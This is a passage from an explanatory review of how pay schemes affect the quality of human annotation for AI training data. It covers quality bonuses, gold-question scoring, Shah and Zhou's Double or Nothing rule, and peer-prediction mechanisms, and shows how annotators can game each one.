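This explains two of the earlier failures. Shaw, Horton and Chen offered a 3-cent bonus on a base payment of 30 cents, which is 10%, the same proportion as 5 cents on 50. Yin, Chen and Sun offered bonuses of 4 to 32 times the base payment. Even the smallest may have raised effort as far as money could, but they had no group without a bonus to compare it with. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in Mason and Watts's study may have learned from the extra instructions how much they had to do, so higher pay gave them no reason to do more.

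### What a worker expects to gain from being careful

Ho and colleagues summarise these results in a formula for what a worker gets out of a task:

U(q) = p·P(base | q) + b·P(bonus | q) − c(q).

Here q is the quality of work she decides to produce, p is the base payment and b is the bonus. P(base | q) and P(bonus | q) are her estimates of how likely she is to receive each payment if she works at that quality. The last term, c(q), is the burden of that work on her, in time and trouble. It can be negative if she enjoys the task or gets satisfaction from doing it well.

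The formula differs from the usual principal-agent model in its first term. Economists normally treat the base payment as certain, so raising it gives the worker no reason to be careful. But if she thinks poor work might go unpaid, a larger base payment gives her more to lose by being careless.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this fits the proofreading results. Suppose a worker thinks that reading carefully instead of quickly raises her chance of approval from 75% to 95% and her chance of a bonus from 30% to 60%. Under ordinary terms, careful reading raises her expected base pay by 20% of 50 cents, or 10 cents. A $1 bonus adds another 30 cents to her expected gain from reading carefully.

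| Pay scheme | Expected gain from careful reading (invented) | Errors found in the experiments, compared with 50 cents on ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents, guaranteed for one error | 0 | 1.5 fewer |
| 50 cents, ordinary terms | 10 cents | – |
| 50 cents and a 5-cent bonus for quality | 11.5 cents | little or no difference |
| $1.50, ordinary terms | 30 cents | 1.3 more |
| 50 cents and a $1 bonus for quality | 40 cents | 1.3 more |

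Workers differ in how tiresome they find careful reading. A worker who would read carefully for 8 cents does so on ordinary terms, while one who wants 25 cents does so only on the terms in the last two rows. As the gain from reading carefully rises, more workers choose to do it, and the average number of errors found goes up.

If workers can choose only between careful and careless work, a bonus changes what they do only when

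gain from care without the bonus < extra cost of care < gain from care with the bonus.

A bonus can fail to improve quality because it adds too little to the reward for careful work, because the worker is already careful without it, or because careful work takes more effort than any reasonable bonus would justify, for example when she lacks the skill to do better. A requester who compares only average quality with and without the bonus can't tell these three cases apart.

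### Tasks on which more effort helps

People do better at proofreading and comparing pictures when they are patient. Ho and colleagues suspected that this was why the bonus had worked, and that a bonus would fail on tasks that were not effort-responsive, where trying harder does not improve the result. Camerer and Hogarth had come to a similar conclusion in a review of 74 papers on payment in laboratory experiments. Ho and colleagues added two transcription tasks, again with a base payment of 50 cents and a $1 bonus, and used the time workers spent as a rough measure of effort.

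| Task | Standard for the $1 bonus | What an extra minute went with | Effect of the bonus on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 75% of the errors others found | 0.42 more errors found | 1.3 more errors found |
| Comparing pictures | 80% of 20 pairs | 0.17 more correct pairs | significantly more correct pairs |
| Copying handwriting | 90% of the words in one of two images | no significant change | no significant change |
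| Transcribing speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words in five of ten clips | no significant change | no significant change |

The handwriting task was probably too easy for a bonus to improve accuracy much (a ceiling effect), since workers without one already copied 95.2% of the words correctly. On the harder of the two images, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.055).

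The speech task had no such ceiling. Ho and colleagues chose short clips of people with heavy accents, and workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. Yet none of the three bonus thresholds made a clear difference, perhaps because listening again does not always help workers make out a word. Out of 97 words, workers with the 85% threshold did better than the control group on 52 and worse on 44, about what chance would produce.

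Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that, before paying for a bonus scheme, requesters give the task to a few workers on fixed pay and plot the quality of their work against the time they took. If the slower workers did no better, a bonus is unlikely to help.

The test is cheap, but it compares different people, and a bonus has to change how each person works. Conscientious workers may be slow and accurate by habit, which would make a task look more responsive to effort than it is. Experts may be fast and accurate, which would hide a real effect of effort. A requester would learn more by asking a randomly chosen half of the pilot group to take twice as long and seeing whether their work improved. Ho and colleagues say that their evidence on this point is not causal. They had only four tasks, which differed in many ways besides how much effort helped.

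The effect of bonuses on label quality is likely to vary within a single AI project. An annotator comparing two answers about drug interactions can look up each claim, and if a bonus leads her to spend another half an hour checking, she may well find a mistake. If she is choosing between two birthday poems, she may know which she prefers within a minute, and a larger bonus would not make her judgement more accurate.

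### A bonus for checking facts

More recent experiments have used tasks closer to the work that AI companies buy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid annotators by the hour to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The annotators could search the web. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The bonus trial used the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these.

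Annotators in the bonus groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. Among annotators who worked without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% for those offered no bonus and 68.9% for those offered one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302).

The bonus was a weaker incentive than its size suggests. Annotators in these experiments rated about 14 sentences an hour. If the standard applied to one hour's work, an annotator with a 67% chance of being right on each sentence had about an 11% chance of reaching 80%. Raising her accuracy to 72% would increase that chance to about 20%. Five more points of accuracy were therefore worth only around 9% of an hour's pay.

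Even so, the bonus seems to have changed how annotators worked. Jain and colleagues report that annotators spent longer on each sentence when they could earn a bonus. Their accuracy on the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong also rose, from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). These annotators never saw the fact-checker's answers, so its mistakes serve here only as a sign that a sentence was hard.

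This is weak evidence that bonuses help on hard items. Jain and colleagues made at least four comparisons of accuracy with and without the bonus. If the bonus did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be nearly one in five. The figures also imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell slightly, from 71.3% to about 70%. A buyer who wanted to offer the bonus only on hard items would first need to know which answers the AI had got wrong.

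Other annotators could see the AI fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. Without a bonus, these annotators relied on it too much and did worse than unaided annotators on the sentences it had got wrong. Annotators who saw the verdict also did worse on those sentences when both groups could earn the bonus, with odds of a correct rating about a third as high as those of unaided annotators. Annotators who saw only search results and selected evidence did not have this problem, but the bonus did not improve their accuracy, which was 73.3% without it and 72.4% with it. The comparisons for annotators with AI help are less secure than those for unaided ones, because Jain and colleagues ran the bonus versions a week after the others.

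Practice may have helped more than the bonus. In a later round with no bonus, unaided annotators from the same pool reached 74.1% on the same 280 sentences, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the bonus. By then many of them had done more fact-checking, both for this study and for other teams at the company. This comparison is not randomised, and the mix of people may have changed between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

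### A prize for the top tenth

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested another kind of bonus with 2,784 annotators. The annotators looked at tables from company reports and checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each figure came with a note that an AI system had suggested it, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the mistakes. Everyone earned £1.95 for ten tables. Half also learned, just before they started, that the most accurate 10% would receive another 75 pence.

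The offer of a prize did not improve accuracy. Annotators who could win it rejected slightly more of the suggested figures, including some correct ones, but Beck and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter.

A prize for the top tenth is a weaker incentive than its size suggests. The 75p prize was 38% of the basic payment, but an annotator with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p, or about 4%. Annotators also couldn't tell how well the others were doing. Nine out of ten had to miss the prize however carefully they all worked, whereas everyone could pass the 25% threshold in the proofreading experiment, although it also depended on other workers.

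Annotators also seem to have lacked some of the knowledge the task required. They caught 82% of the figures with a misspelling or a made-up number and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those where they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of annotators judged it correctly. A prize would not teach them the difference, although the instructions might have.

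The results on time show that it can be hard to tell whether a task is effort-responsive. The simple correlation between annotators' accuracy and the time they spent was close to zero, and a requester who looked only at that would have concluded that effort made no difference. But when Beck and colleagues divided annotators into four groups by time and controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the slower groups were more accurate.

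### Why bonuses fail

Several of these bonuses probably failed because they were too small. That is the best explanation for the 3-cent bonus in Shaw, Horton and Chen's study and the 5-cent bonus for proofreading, and a plausible one for the top-tenth prize. Researchers rarely give much thought to such amounts. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. In 47 of them, researchers offered a bonus on top of base pay, but they mostly set base pay by rule of thumb and did not explain the amount. It is hard to learn much about incentives in general from the failure of a bonus whose size was chosen arbitrarily.

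Yet some very small payments do work. In *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (2019), Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues invited 2,700 workers to spend ten minutes typing fragments of an old Latin text for $2. Some also got 1 cent per fragment, and others got 5 cents. Both rates raised output by about 6%. At 1 cent per fragment, a typical worker earned an extra 24 cents, or 12% of the basic fee, which is close to the 10% that had failed elsewhere. But these workers earned extra for every fragment they submitted, whereas a threshold bonus pays nothing to someone who just misses the threshold. The extra pay also rewarded speed, and typing faster may be easier than becoming more accurate.

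On accented speech, workers could triple their pay and still did no better, so a small bonus cannot explain the result. The limit was more likely ability, as it probably was in the fact-checking trial. Annotators there slowed down when offered a bonus, so they must have noticed it and had room to try harder, but their overall accuracy barely changed. They later improved without a bonus, which also suggests that they needed practice more than motivation.

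When individual annotators have reached their limit, a buyer can still improve accuracy by paying several people to label each item. In one round of the fact-checking study, annotators who could see the AI fact-checker's evidence were right 75.1% of the time on the same 280 sentences. When Jain and colleagues took the majority answer of several annotators on each sentence, accuracy rose to 84.5%. This method is expensive, but it improved accuracy more than the bonus did. It works only when people make different mistakes. If most annotators misunderstand the same reporting rule, a majority vote will repeat their error.

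Other workers may have been trying hard already. In an experiment by Fest and colleagues, the text workers typed differed from the original by about 1.8% on average, whatever the pay scheme. The researchers had expected people on piece rates to type faster and make more mistakes, as the flat-wage factory workers in Fujian had done. They then told another 400 workers that nobody would check for typing errors and that everyone would get automatic approval. These workers were no faster and no less accurate than the others. Fest and colleagues conclude that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job.

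That is hard to reconcile with the proofreading experiment, in which guaranteed pay made workers less careful. The wording of the guarantee may explain the difference. Ho and colleagues told workers that finding one error was enough, while Fest and colleagues removed the risk of rejection without suggesting that poor work was acceptable. If so, the fear of rejection may matter less than the proofreading results suggest, and a low stated target may matter more. The tasks also differed. A worker who skims an article can miss many errors, while a typist may save little time by being careless.

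Selection may also partly explain why the bonuses had little effect. Fest and colleagues admitted only workers who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate of 98%, which excluded most habitually careless people. Beck and colleagues suspect that their annotators were already working hard, partly because some wrote in to say how motivated they were. A vendor that screens applicants strictly and drops people with low scores may likewise find that a bonus adds little.

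### The researchers already had the answers

These researchers could all check the work against answers they already had. Ho and colleagues had planted the spelling errors, Beck and colleagues had figures from experts, and three specially trained people had judged every sentence for the fact-checking study. An annotator in these experiments could therefore raise her score only by being right more often, unlike in the earlier example of medical answers, where the reviewer's grade rewarded references more than checking.

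The successes are therefore close to a best case. If a requester had no list of planted errors and paid proofreaders by the number of corrections they submitted, the bonus that led them to find 1.3 more real errors might lead them to make a dozen needless changes. The failures are more likely to apply to ordinary annotation work. If a $1 bonus does not improve a transcript when the payer can count every wrong word, there is little reason to expect a bonus based on a reviewer's quick impression to do better.

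Buyers of preference data usually have no list of right answers, and making one is expensive. A buyer who had paid three trained people to judge every item would no longer need the annotators' labels. In practice, buyers must either check annotators against known answers on a small part of the work, as in Liu and colleagues' trial of gold questions, or compare annotators with one another, as in experiments on peer prediction.

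## Paying by performance on questions with known answers

A vendor can base an annotator's pay on just a few dozen gold questions, which are items in a batch whose correct answers are already known. The scheme works only if she takes as much care over the other items.

### From gold questions to a payment

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for preference data. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 pairs of answers for an annotator to judge. It mixes in 25 more pairs for which it is sure which answer is better. When the annotator has finished, the vendor compares her choices on those 25 with the answer key.

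The vendor then turns her score into an estimate of her care. In the simplest model, she judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the others. If every careful reader would choose the answer in the key, she will on average get this share of the gold questions right:

η + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + η)/2.

An annotator who answers 23 of 25 gold questions correctly (92%) therefore seems to have been careful on 84% of the items. This rough estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which would fall to about 5 points with 100 gold questions and the same score.

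A vendor might pay an annotator $20 for a batch, plus a threshold bonus of $10 if she gets at least 22 of the known-answer questions right. Or it might replace the bonus with linear pay of 40 cents for each right answer. If she gets 21 right instead of 23, her total falls from $30 to $20 under the threshold bonus, and from $29.20 to $28.40 under linear pay.

### How effort settles near the pass line

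More gold questions should make a careful annotator less likely to lose the bonus through bad luck. Suppose the pass line is 80% and she gets 90% of them right on average. She will fail about 3.3% of the time with 25 gold questions, but less than 0.1% with 100.

That calculation assumes she keeps working as carefully. With 100 questions, she could let her accuracy slip to 87% and still fail only 1.7% of the time, about half her risk with 25. The effort she saves may well be worth more to her than the small extra risk. Better measurement therefore lets her work closer to the pass line. The proofreaders who knew that five errors would earn them the bonus may have reasoned similarly when they read less carefully.

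In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare the payer's result under performance pay with an ideal case in which the payer can see how careful the annotator is and pay for exactly the care it wants. The payer falls short of this ideal because an annotator who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept the chance of working carefully and still missing the bonus. With n gold questions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus and 1/n under linear pay. The paper on gold questions extends the threshold bonus result from right-or-wrong labels to many other measures, such as quality scores for written answers.

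The slower rate comes from the annotator's own calculation. If her measured quality varies around her true level of care θ in a normal distribution, a little more care gains her

b·√(n/2π)·exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2),

where b is the value of the bonus to her and τ is the pass line. This is a bell curve centred on the pass line. Extra care is worth most to someone on the borderline and very little to someone well above it.

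As n rises, the curve gets taller and narrower. The annotator takes more care until more effort is no longer worth it to her, which happens slightly above the line, at a distance roughly proportional to √(log n / n). At that point, her chance of failing and the risk for which the payer has to compensate her are both roughly proportional to 1/√(n log n). Linear pay depends on her average score, with no line for her to stay close to, and the variance of that average falls in proportion to 1/n.

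| Gold questions (n) | Threshold bonus, 1/√(n log n) | Linear pay, 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.111 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out constants that depend on the annotator and the work, so they measure how much the payer gains from asking more questions, not whether linear pay is better with 25. Going from 25 to 100 questions cuts the shortfall by 58% under a threshold bonus and by 75% under linear pay. A 75% cut under the threshold bonus would take about 236 questions. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other pay rule can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

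A threshold bonus gives the payer clearer control over effort. Under linear pay, the annotator's care depends on how tiring she finds careful work, and a payer that misjudges this will get more or less care than it wanted. Under a threshold bonus with many gold questions, she works to a standard slightly above the threshold whether she finds careful work fairly easy or fairly tiring, so the payer can set the threshold slightly below the standard it wants.

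These rates mainly assume that the annotator is risk-averse and that she can vary her effort continuously. If she cared only about her average pay, linear pay could reach the ideal with a single gold question, because she wouldn't mind luck affecting her score. If she could only either read both answers properly or click at random, the shortfall under a threshold bonus would shrink exponentially as n rose, because she would have no slightly lazier option to switch to. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had already shown this for a fixed set of effort levels. Continuous effort is probably more realistic, since an annotator can always read a little faster. But the evidence for the rates comes from proofs and simulated annotators, not experiments with people.

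### Double or Nothing

Both kinds of pay give an annotator a reason to guess when she doesn't know the answer, because a wrong answer earns her no less than a blank. Her guess is then recorded as if it were a judgement. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) proposed an "I'm not sure" button and a pay rule that makes it worth using.

In one example, the reward starts at 10 cents and there are three gold questions, whose answers are already known. Each right answer doubles the reward, each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker earns 80 cents for three right answers, 40 cents for two right answers and one "I'm not sure", and 10 cents for answering "I'm not sure" to all three.

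If a worker thinks she has a probability p of being right, answering multiplies her expected reward by 2p, so she should answer only when p is above one half. Suppose she has to name the breeds of three dogs and is 90% sure of two and 40% sure of the third. If she skips the third, she can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 40, or 32.4 cents. If she guesses, she can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 80, or 25.9 cents. She doesn't know which questions in the batch are gold, so she has the same reason to skip any question on which she is less than 50% sure.

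The payer can choose a different confidence level T by multiplying the reward by 1/T for each right answer. With only two possible answers, as in most preference data, T has to be above one half, because a worker is always at least 50% sure of the answer she thinks more likely.

Shah and Zhou wanted a rule that makes skipping pay exactly when confidence is below T. They also required that a worker who gets every answer she attempts wrong should receive no bonus, a condition they call "no free lunch". They prove that only their rule does both. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

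T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Under the no-free-lunch condition, a worker who gets one question wrong and skips the others receives no bonus. If she answers one of the skipped questions instead, the right-hand side of the equation is still zero. Because payments cannot be negative, both payments on the left must also be zero, even the one for a right answer. The same argument applies to each remaining question, so one wrong answer must cost her the whole bonus, however well she does on the rest.

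The rule also pays very little to people who click at random. On three gold questions with two options each, they have a one-in-eight chance of earning 80 cents, so they earn 10 cents on average. If the payer divided the 80 cents equally between the three questions, they would earn 40 cents on average. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule with the right incentive to skip pays random clickers less. But the payer can't refuse to pay someone who skips everything, because a worker who was unsure of every answer would then have nothing to lose by guessing.

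Double or Nothing becomes harsher as the number of gold questions grows. A conscientious annotator who answers every gold question and is right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of keeping her bonus with three questions, 28% with 25, and 0.6% with 100. As questions are added, her pay under this rule depends more on luck, while linear pay becomes steadier.

Shah and Zhou mostly assume that workers care only about their average earnings. They argue that this is reasonable because each task takes a few minutes and pays tens of cents, and workers do tens to hundreds of them a day, so luck soon averages out. That is plausible on Mechanical Turk, but much less so for an annotator whose score on gold questions determines whether she stays on a well-paid project. Risk aversion seems a better assumption in her case.

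In 2013, they tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and transcribing number plates. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form and earned a fixed sum per right answer, 35 had the "I'm not sure" button and the multiplying reward, and 35 could also state how confident they were. The nine tasks produced 945 pieces of work in all.

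In the bridge task, an "absolutely sure" answer from a worker in the third group multiplied the reward by 1.5 if it was right and reduced it to zero if it was wrong. A "moderately sure" answer multiplied the reward by 1.4 if it was right and halved it if it was wrong. A worker would therefore earn the most on average by skipping when she was less than 56% sure, choosing "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and choosing "absolutely sure" above that.

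Workers with either new form made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted, and the payer spent about the same or less in most tasks. Some of this improvement occurs simply because workers skipped hard questions, so the ones they attempted were easier on average. Shah and Zhou therefore also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on every question in the five multiple-choice tasks. The group with the skip button usually had fewer errors in its majority votes than the ordinary group, and in many cases it had at most half as many.

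These results don't show that the pay rule worked, because the workers who had the new rule also had the button, which alone may have caused the improvement. A group with the button and ordinary pay would have separated the two effects. Shah and Zhou call their experiments preliminary, and they doubt that people who had seen the rule for only a few minutes fully understood it. They don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to make much difference.

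### Choosing the gold questions

Liu and colleagues say that a good gold question should have an answer that is certain and should look like the other items.

Certainty matters because a wrong answer to a disputed question says little about care. The value of a question can be measured by its Fisher information, which is how much one answer to it tells the payer about η. If a share p of careful readers would choose the answer in the key, then in the model from *How Humans Help LLMs* this is

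c² / (1 − c²η²), where c = 2p − 1.

For an annotator who is careful on 90% of items, a question on which 99% of careful readers agree has a value of about 4.3, while one on which only 60% agree has a value of 0.04. The payer would need about a hundred questions of the second kind to learn as much as from one of the first.

The second criterion matters because the payer wants to know how the annotator works on the whole batch. Annotators can sometimes recognise gold questions, and their scores on those questions are then a poor measure of the rest of their work.

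Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find suitable questions cheaply. The model's scores give a Bradley-Terry probability for each pair, and the closer this probability is to 0 or 1, the more certain the prediction. The payer uses the pairs with the most certain predictions as gold questions. These have the same format as the ordinary items because they come from the same data.

Liu and colleagues checked a reward model called Skywork against six sets of preference data. In most sets, it agreed with the recorded choice on more than 90% of the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. Two other reward models gave similar results. The choices in one set, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4's ratings, so the result for that set only shows that two AI systems agree. Even at 95% agreement, an answer key of 100 questions could contain five answers that the original annotators would dispute. Liu and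 colleagues suggest having human experts check the model's shortlist and using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

### The trial with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues tested the selected questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base payment.

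Half the annotators saw two unmarked gold questions, both pairs that the reward model had selected. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to choose. Survey researchers often use such instructions to find people who aren't reading. Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
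|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

For both types of question, annotators who passed did better on the other pairs than those who failed. The gap was larger for the questions selected by the reward model, which suggests that those questions are better at identifying careful annotators. This is plausible because passing them requires judging which answer is safer, while passing the other type only requires noticing an instruction.

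However, the evidence that one type is better than the other is weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, or less than a third of one answer out of seven. With 45 people in each group, the standard error of that difference would be at least 5 points if every answer were independent, so chance could easily have produced it. Two gold questions are also very few, since someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing both.

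Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that the selected questions have a stronger influence on how annotators behave. The trial can't show this, because both groups could earn the same bonus and the table compares annotators who passed with those who failed. Those who passed probably differed from those who failed in care or ability before they started. To find out whether the bonus made annotators more careful, the researchers would have needed to give another group the same gold questions without a bonus, then compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

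### Easy questions and the reward model's habits

The seven ordinary pairs in the trial were also atypical. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. The trial therefore shows that people who do well on very clear pairs also do well on other fairly clear ones.

In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined in *How Humans Help LLMs*, most pairs of replies were close calls. An annotator might notice that one reply explains how to commit a crime, but pick at random whenever both replies look reasonable. She could pass every gold question and still contribute mostly noise on the close calls. The client also has the most to learn from the close calls, since its reward model can already predict the answers to the gold questions.

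The two criteria therefore conflict. When most ordinary items are close calls, a question whose answer is certain stands out, even if its format is the same. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for gold questions rewards the part of the job that the payer can measure, which here is noticing obvious differences.

Selecting gold questions with a reward model adds another bias, because it favours pairs on which the model's own biases point to the right answer. Suppose a model has learned to add 2 points to the longer of two answers, and that the better answer in every pair should score 3 points higher. If the better answer is longer, it leads by 5 points and the model gives it a 99% probability of being better. If it is shorter, it leads by only 1 point and the probability is 73%. A payer that takes only pairs above 90% will end up with gold questions on which the longer answer is always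 right.

An annotator who always picks the longer answer would then get every gold question right, and the payer would estimate that she had been careful on every item. If the longer answer is better in only half the ordinary pairs, she would do no better than chance on those. Experts who check the shortlist can remove wrong answers from the key, but they won't see the pairs the model left out. Liu and colleagues did not test for this bias, and its size would depend on the reward model.

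A gold question can have a certain answer without being easy. A payer could take two good medical answers and change the dosage in the longer, better-formatted one. The payer would know which answer was wrong, but an annotator would have to check the dosage. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues described a way to automate part of this by altering data that people had already labelled. Sentinel tasks apply a similar idea to suggestions from an AI assistant.

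This method works for mistakes of fact. It helps little when an annotator has to decide which of two condolence letters is kinder, because the payer can't plant a mistake that all careful readers would agree is one. The payer could instead show her the same pair twice, as in self-consistency monitoring, or compare her choice with other people's.

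## Paying for agreement when no answer is known

Careful annotators can disagree about matters of taste, and some may have no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, made up preferences on the spot, or understood the same question differently. They argue that these problems are common in the value judgements that matter most for training AI. For example, an annotator who has never thought about whether a chatbot should joke about religion still has to choose between two replies.

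### A bonus for matching other people

The simplest rule is to pay an annotator when her answer matches someone else's. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces the idea to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish. Two players saw the same picture, typed words to describe it, and scored points when their words matched. To prevent collusion, the game banned some words and paired players at random for each picture.

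Under this rule, players do best to type what they expect their partner to type. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. The payer loses the expert's extra information. Similarly, suppose a pharmacist notices that the more appealing of two answers gives an outdated dose. If she thinks most annotators will miss the error, she would expect to lose money by choosing the other answer.

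The rule has the same effect on matters of taste. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer direct replies to gentle ones, and a vendor pays 10 cents whenever an annotator matches a randomly chosen colleague. Over 100 pairs, someone who prefers gentle replies earns about $3 if she answers honestly and about $7 if she always picks the direct reply. If everyone in the minority does this, the data will show a unanimous preference for direct replies, even though 30% of annotators prefer gentle ones.

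People sometimes answer honestly under this rule because they wrongly assume that most others share their opinion (the false-consensus effect). An annotator who sees her agreement score every week is unlikely to keep assuming this.

### Peer prediction and the Halloween experiment

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a more sophisticated rule, called peer prediction, in 2005. When an annotator spots a flaw in a reply, she also learns something about what another careful reader is likely to report. The payer pays her according to how well her report predicts the other reader's. If the payer knows how people's observations are related, it can set the payments so that she earns most by reporting what she saw, provided everyone else is honest.

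In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a version of this rule in 861 games with nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. In the game's story, children collecting sweets visit one of two types of house, each equally likely. At one type, 20% of the sweets are M&M's, and at the other, 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he compares each child's claim with another child's and pays as follows.

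| Her claim | Other child claims M&M's | Other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A child who receives M&M's is probably at the house with more of them, so there is a 59% chance that another child also received M&M's. If the others are honest, she earns 92 cents on average by telling the truth and 67 cents by lying. If she receives gummy bears, she earns 90 cents by telling the truth and 57 cents by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no child can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

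But if the children all claim M&M's regardless of what they received, each earns $1.50, compared with an average of 91 cents for honesty. More generally, honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium under peer prediction, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*.

In the first version of the experiment, workers who had passed a quiz on the rules played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three. They received $1 plus their average reward per round. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. The share of games in which all three players followed the strategy of always claiming M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% by the end, when only 5% of games had settled on honesty.

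Changing the payments did not make the groups honest. When the clown paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, in 36% of games. In another version, groups of four earned only 15 cents each if they all made the same claim, while honesty paid 50 cents on average. Groups settled on a single claim in fewer than 2% of these games, but they did not settle on honesty in any of them.

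Another 411 workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with about 15% in the first version. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that the peer-prediction payments prompted people to look for strategies they would not otherwise have considered.

In this game, though, telling the truth was as easy as lying. An annotator who has to read two long replies to give an honest opinion can save a lot of effort by making one up, so flat pay might work much less well for her. Participants on flat pay also could not see other people's claims, so payment was not the only difference between the groups. Annotators who never see each other's answers would find it harder to settle on a shared strategy, unless something in the replies suggested the same one to all of them.

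### Subtracting the agreement that requires no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule under which people earn nothing by always giving the same answer. It pays

agreement on a shared item − expected agreement across different items.

The first term is 1 if two annotators give the same answer on an item and 0 if they don't. The second is how often they would match by coincidence, which the payer calculates from how often each gave each answer on other items that only one of them has judged. An annotator earns money on average only if she and her partner agree more often about the same item than about unrelated ones.

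Suppose annotators choose the better of two replies, and the first is better in half the pairs. Two careful annotators are each right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Across different items they agree half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 per item on average. Two annotators who always pick the first reply earn 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The payer multiplies these amounts by a sum large enough to make careful reading worthwhile.

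Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays annotators more than careful, honest work, but they assume that an annotator who makes no effort can only guess at random. In practice, she can see at a glance which reply is longer. If the longer reply comes first in half the pairs, two annotators who always choose the longer reply agree on every shared item and on half the unrelated ones. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times as much as the careful pair and as much as two annotators who are never wrong.

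An annotator's best choice depends on what the other annotators do. The table shows what she earns per item if the longer reply is also the better one in 70% of pairs.

| Her method | Partner judges carefully | Partner picks the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Picks the longer reply | 0.12 | 0.50 |

If the payer multiplies these amounts by $1, an annotator who reads carefully earns 6 cents more per item when her partner also reads carefully, and 38 cents less when her partner picks the longer reply. Even if everyone starts out reading carefully, an annotator will stop if 6 cents per item doesn't make up for the extra effort. The payer could increase the multiplier, but this would also increase what annotators earn if they all pick the longer reply.

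Vendors can make the same mistake when they report on the quality of their data. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes a common measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The top line is essentially the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment. In this example, the careful pair have a kappa of 0.36, while the pair who go by length have a kappa of 1, meaning perfect agreement. A client that judged the data by kappa would prefer the second pair's work.

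### Occasional checks against trusted answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem affects every payment rule that uses only the participants' reports and doesn't require the payer to know in advance how those reports are related. Under any such rule, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting something they can observe with little effort than by working carefully. In the paper's main example, students grade each other's essays and can see the length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance.

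The reason is that the payer sees only the pattern of answers. If judging essays by length produces the same pattern of agreement as reading them carefully, the rule has to pay the same for both. Judging by length takes less effort, so students prefer it.

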